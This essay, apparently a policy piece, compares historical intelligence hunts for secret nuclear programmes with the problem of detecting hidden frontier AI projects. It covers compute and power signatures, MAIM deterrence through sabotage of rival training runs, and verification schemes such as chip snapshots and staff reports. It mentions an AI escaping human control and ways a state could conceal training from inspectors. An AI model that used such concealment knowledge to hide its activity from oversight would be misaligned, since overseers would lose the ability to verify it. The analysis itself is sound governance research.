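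An office in London then tried to locate up to 50 German nuclear scientists and their laboratories, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014). Its staff read German journals and newspapers, questioned refugees, and used aerial photographs to estimate how much uranium ore was leaving a Czech mine. They expected that finding a few famous physicists would lead them to the rest, because such a large project would have to bring them together.

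The Alsos mission, a unit of soldiers and scientists, took the resulting dossiers into France and Germany behind the Allied armies. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, recalled in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* that papers found in Strasbourg in November 1944 showed that Germany had no atomic weapon and was far behind in reactor research. By the end of the war, the mission had captured most of the key scientists.

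Alsos used the lists to decide where to go, but they had gaps. Late in 1944 the mission still did not know where Werner Heisenberg, Otto Hahn and Carl von Weizsäcker were. The captured papers settled the question, but an agency studying a foreign AI lab in peacetime cannot send soldiers to collect its files.

Peierls had reached much the same answer from published sources. He had fled Germany for Britain, where he gave British intelligence a list of names that began with Heisenberg. In an oral history published by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), he recalled that officials thought Heisenberg a peculiar choice, because he had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and they had no record of his leaving the country. Horrified, Peierls began his own search. A German journal listed the physics lectures at every university each term, and nearly all the physicists, though not Heisenberg, were teaching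 their usual subjects in their usual places. Peierls concluded that Germany was doing some mild work but had no crash programme. He trusted the lists because a false entry would have attracted attention at the university.

American analysts inferred a secret German project from the opposite of Flerov's evidence. According to Houghton, they noticed that prominent German scientists were still publishing on atomic physics and isotope separation, subjects that American censors had closed, and decided that Germany was trying to trick them. An analyst who accepts both this argument and Flerov's inference from silence will suspect a secret project whether or not scientists are publishing.

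After the war, American analysts knew that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb but badly misjudged when it would have one. In July 1948 Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, gave President Truman the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which called a bomb by mid-1950 "remotely possible" and gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The first Soviet test took place on August 29, 1949, and Flerov attended it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. On September 20, three weeks after the test, CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date in another paper. Truman announced the test three days later (Burr 2009).

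These analysts understood the science. Many were physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). They had hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers, but Soviet scientists had stopped publishing anything useful. So they turned to the amount of uranium in Soviet ground, which they thought they could measure. They believed that poor ore and Western export controls would hold the project back.

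Meanwhile a source at a factory in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. That was six to ten times what the United States made in a year. Engineers could use such calcium to extract uranium metal, and nobody had any other use for so much of it. The analysts calculated that the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. They set this figure aside because it did not fit their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves, which rested on prewar geological surveys.

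The reserves estimate was wrong. Holloway said that in August 1945 even the Soviet leaders had not known where their uranium would come from, but in 1946 they found large deposits in eastern Germany. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project in some way, about 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe, mostly in mining. Some of these people were in occupied Germany, where Western agencies had sources, but the CIA got the date wrong.

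Steury considers several explanations, including overconfidence and scientists' unfamiliarity with evidence from secret sources. He also notes that the responsible CIA office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the Soviet bomb. Houghton puts more weight on Americans' low opinion of Soviet science and on the scattering of the wartime team among several agencies. The explanations fit together, because officials who expect little of a rival have little reason to keep a good team watching it.

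The Air Force detected the test by physical means. On September 3, a plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on a filter. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes, but these false alarms did little harm because scientists could check the evidence before anyone acted.

Hillenkoetter told Congress that the CIA's estimate had been off by only "a few months", but he was measuring from mid-1950, the earliest date the analysts had thought possible. The Soviet test came nearly four years before the date they had called most probable. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949), which corrected the record in October, also compared the test date with mid-1950.

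A sustained effort can identify the scientists behind a hidden project, as happened with Iran's nuclear programme. In March 2007 the UN Security Council named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a senior defence ministry scientist, in a sanctions resolution. Between 2010 and 2012 assassins killed four people linked to the programme and wounded Fereydoon Abbasi, who later ran Iran's atomic energy organisation. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive on past weapons work from a Tehran warehouse. Attackers killed Fakhrizadeh in November 2020. In June 2025 Israel killed at least 14 more scientists, according to its ambassador to France, and Abbasi was among the dead.

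Besides their names, Israel had to know what these people did and where to find them, although Iran was trying to protect at least the most important. It had many years to learn this and many kinds of sources, including international inspectors' reports, purchasing records, university posts and informants. Outsiders cannot check whether everyone it killed did important work, and the attacks also killed bystanders.

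Identifying the scientists also did not settle what Iran intended. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Three months later Israel justified its attack by saying Iran was close to having one.

### What carries over to AI

The searchers who did well were looking for members of a small profession. Many of the scientists had studied or worked together, and Peierls had once been Heisenberg's assistant, so he already knew whom to look for. Nuclear work also required unusual materials, and people in or near the projects were willing to talk. An agency looking for a hidden AI project has fewer of these advantages.

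| Clue | Nuclear weapons projects | Frontier AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | A small group, many of them known abroad | Thousands of engineers, many of whom have never published |
| Changes of job | A professor who stops lecturing stands out | Engineers often move between companies |
| Materials | Uranium, heavy water, very pure calcium | Advanced chips, mostly in ordinary commercial use |
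| Sites | Mines, reactors and enrichment plants | Data centres that look like commercial ones |
| Proof of success | An explosion that leaves debris in the air | A test result on the lab's own computers |

The last row matters most. The Air Force could correct the CIA's mistake within weeks because a bomb test spreads radioactive dust across an ocean. A lab can train a model, test it and use it for its own research without producing any physical sign of how good the model is.

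Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, and in some ways they are easier to track, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones and keep sales records. But analysts could repeat the uranium mistake. Suppose an analyst believes that export controls have limited a Chinese lab to 20,000 chips, then hears from a good source that the lab has trained a model that should need 100,000. The analyst may dismiss the source, as the CIA's analysts dismissed the calcium, instead of correcting the chip estimate. The lab might also have found a more efficient method. During the war, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, worried that German scientists would find simple solutions to problems his own staff found very hard.

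Better methods are the hardest part of an AI project to detect from outside. An idea that halves the computing needed to train a model may take up only a few pages of notes, without changing how the building looks. Staff moves are easier to follow but are weaker evidence than they once were. Flerov could learn something from missing papers because physicists normally published. Commercial AI labs now publish so little that a researcher who stops publishing has probably just taken a job at one.

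A project that rents ordinary cloud capacity would be even harder to spot, because its chips might be in a building that also serves many other customers. The cloud company knows how much each customer uses, so an agency would learn far more from the company's records than from photographs of the building. An American agency might get these records from an American company through a court order, but it would usually need a spy to get them from a Chinese one.

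Human sources remain the most promising way to find a hidden project. Frontier labs employ hundreds or thousands of people, who have friends at other labs and often change jobs. Some would object to a secret project, and others would boast about it. Human sources may become less useful as labs hand more of their research to AI, because a project with 50 employees has far fewer people who might talk than one with 2,000.

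### A site that needs 140 megawatts

A project that does need a large site of its own will have trouble hiding its demand for electricity. Suppose it has 100,000 chips that need about 1.4 kilowatts each, slightly less than in the earlier example:

100,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 140,000 kilowatts = 140 megawatts

That is about as much as 115,000 American homes use on average. The site would need a large substation and high-voltage lines, or its own power station. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so the site would also need a lot of cooling equipment. If its backup generators supplied 3 megawatts each, it would need 47 of them to keep every chip running through a power cut.

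Commercial satellite images can show all of this. With pictures from several dates, an analyst can tell how fast the builders are working and roughly when each hall will be ready. The cooling equipment gives an upper limit on how much heat the site can remove, and therefore on how much power it can use over long periods. Infrared images may show whether it is running.

Estimating computing power from electricity use is less certain. If the chips were a newer type that needed 2 kilowatts each, 140 megawatts would run only 70,000 of them, but each might do several times as much work. An analyst who did not know the type of chip could easily misjudge the site's total computing power by a factor of two or three.

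The images would not show who owned the computers inside. The land records may name a property developer that leases the building to a cloud company, which rents the chips to a lab. The images also would not show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers, or how good the model was.

An agency that watched a country steadily would probably notice a new site of this size before it opened, but might classify it as another commercial data centre. It would be much less likely to notice a secret project inside a known lab, and American companies already keep unreleased models in their labs. Most frontier labs already have the chips, the power and an ordinary reason to use both, so a secret project seems more likely to be inside a known lab than at a new site.

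### Deterrence by sabotage

Officials care about hidden projects partly because of how states might react to them. In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND warned senators that a race for artificial general intelligence could trigger conflict. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) says the government should plan for technological surprise, including the possibility that China gets ahead.

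That month Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that rival states would hold each other back through what they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed. Their reasoning runs as follows:

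1. A state with AI far better than anyone else's could dominate its rivals, or could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop it from getting that far.
3. They have the means, because data centres are large and hard to defend. They could begin with spying, go on to cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and as a last resort bomb the site.
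4. Each state expects this response, so none makes an all-out attempt.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described this as the situation that already existed between the great powers, and wanted to make it more stable. They recommended that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and become more open about their projects.

The second and third steps work only if a state can tell what its rival is doing. This is less of a problem for nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot reliably observe how close a rival is to superintelligence. Visible signs such as chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, as DeepSeek's success with modest resources suggested. A state could miss a breakthrough,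 or sabotage a rival that had not made one.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that deterrence can work without an exact line, as it often has between nuclear powers, and that states can make their limits clearer over time. They also expected spies to learn a lot, because labs have many employees and imperfect security. Their main warning sign is an attempt to hand AI research over to AI so that progress speeds up sharply. Such an effort would use a lot of computing power and be hard to keep from the staff.

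The historical cases support part of this reply. Determined agencies have often identified the people in a secret project, and a frontier lab should be easier to penetrate than Stalin's bomb programme. But MAIM also requires good timing. In 1949 the CIA knew that the Soviet project existed and had the names of some of the German scientists working on it, but was still wrong by nearly four years about when it would produce a bomb. A state that wanted to stop a rival just before a decisive advance might have only a few months to act. Automated research is also a matter of degree. Labs already use AI for much of their programming, so a spy would have to report how far the automation had gone and how much difference it was making, which the lab's own managers may disagree about.

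False alarms would also be much more dangerous than they were for the Air Force, when scientists could test the next air sample. A government that feared a rival was weeks from a breakthrough might feel it had no time to check. The United States went to war with Iraq in 2003 partly because of its supposed weapons programmes, and Houghton counts the CIA's failed assessment of Iraq's nuclear programme among the signs that the wartime success against Germany is hard to repeat.

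Some protective measures would make the problem worse. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND lists ways to prevent attacks on AI projects. A state can harden or conceal its facilities to make an attack less likely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals, for instance by being more open. Concealment may protect a site, but it also leaves rivals unsure what the site contains, and a rival that believes the worst has more reason to attack. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right.

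The contributors disagree about how great the danger is. Sarah Kreps thinks the riskiest time is a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of each other's abilities, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in effect that speed leads to cut corners and accidents. James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that AGI would let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or block its missiles. If Fearon is right and leaders agree with him, China and the United States have less reason to bomb each other's data centres, and failing to detect a project would matter less. MAIM would then be a weaker deterrent, but states would also need it less.

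### Checking an agreement

Two governments could instead agree on limits and let each other check compliance. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the RAND collection, think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI. Nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities that do little else, whereas civilian and military AI often run on the same computers and may be the same program. To be sure a country was complying, an inspector would have to look through its commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

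Researchers who work on verification are more hopeful, but mostly because they set narrower limits. An agreement might cover only training runs above a certain amount of compute. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) compares ten ways to catch violations of such a rule, grouped by how much cooperation they need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) adds detail on monitoring devices and evidence from staff. The table combines the main ideas.

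| Method | What it could reveal | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, energy data, customs and financial records | A large undeclared site | No permission from the other state |
| Visits to data centres, chip factories and labs | Broken rules at sites that inspectors know about | The other state's consent |
| Reports from the chips themselves, or from devices attached to them | A forbidden training run on known chips | Hardware that resists tampering, much of which nobody has built or thoroughly tested |
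| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | A secret project, including one at a known site | Employees who dare to speak |

The methods in the middle two rows could work very well on declared chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that each came from a permitted training run.

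A small sample would be enough to catch a large violation. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors check n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one of the 10,000 is:

1 − 0.99^n

With 300 chips, that is about 95%. The inspectors would not need to read every company's secrets, which answers part of Vaynman and Volpe's objection. But the calculation assumes that the snapshots are genuine and that every chip is on the list.

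Undeclared chips are a much harder problem, as undeclared nuclear materials were. Before the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere, and even in other buildings at a site they visited. They discovered the programme's full extent only after Iraq lost the war. The International Atomic Energy Agency then asked states for wider access and more information, so it could look for what they had not declared.

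For AI, inspectors could compare the number of chips that factories had made with the number that owners could show them. The count would have to be very accurate. If manufacturers had sold 10 million advanced chips, inspectors who accounted for 99% of them would still be missing 100,000, enough to fill the 140-megawatt site. Most of the missing chips would probably be broken, in storage or wrongly recorded. Inspectors would do better if they started counting when a new type of chip went on sale, because they would never find all the older ones.

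Satellite images would then help narrow the search, since missing chips do no harm until they are used, and using them takes power. An agency that found a site with 140 megawatts of cooling and no declared chips would have good reason to ask for a visit. A refusal would not prove a violation, but the agency could then concentrate its other sources on that site.

Vaynman and Volpe prefer to start with a smaller "cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on ways to make military AI systems recognisable, such as watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to large markets. Such an agreement could make it easier to tell what a known system is for, but it would do little to reveal a lab that stayed outside the group and kept its best model secret.

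Evidence from staff is the only method in the table that could reveal a forbidden project on undeclared chips, a secret purpose at a declared site, or a new training method that had made the agreed compute limit too high. It would also be the hardest to arrange between China and the United States. An employee who reported a secret project to foreign inspectors would probably face prosecution at home, and either government could suspect that the inspectors were recruiting spies.
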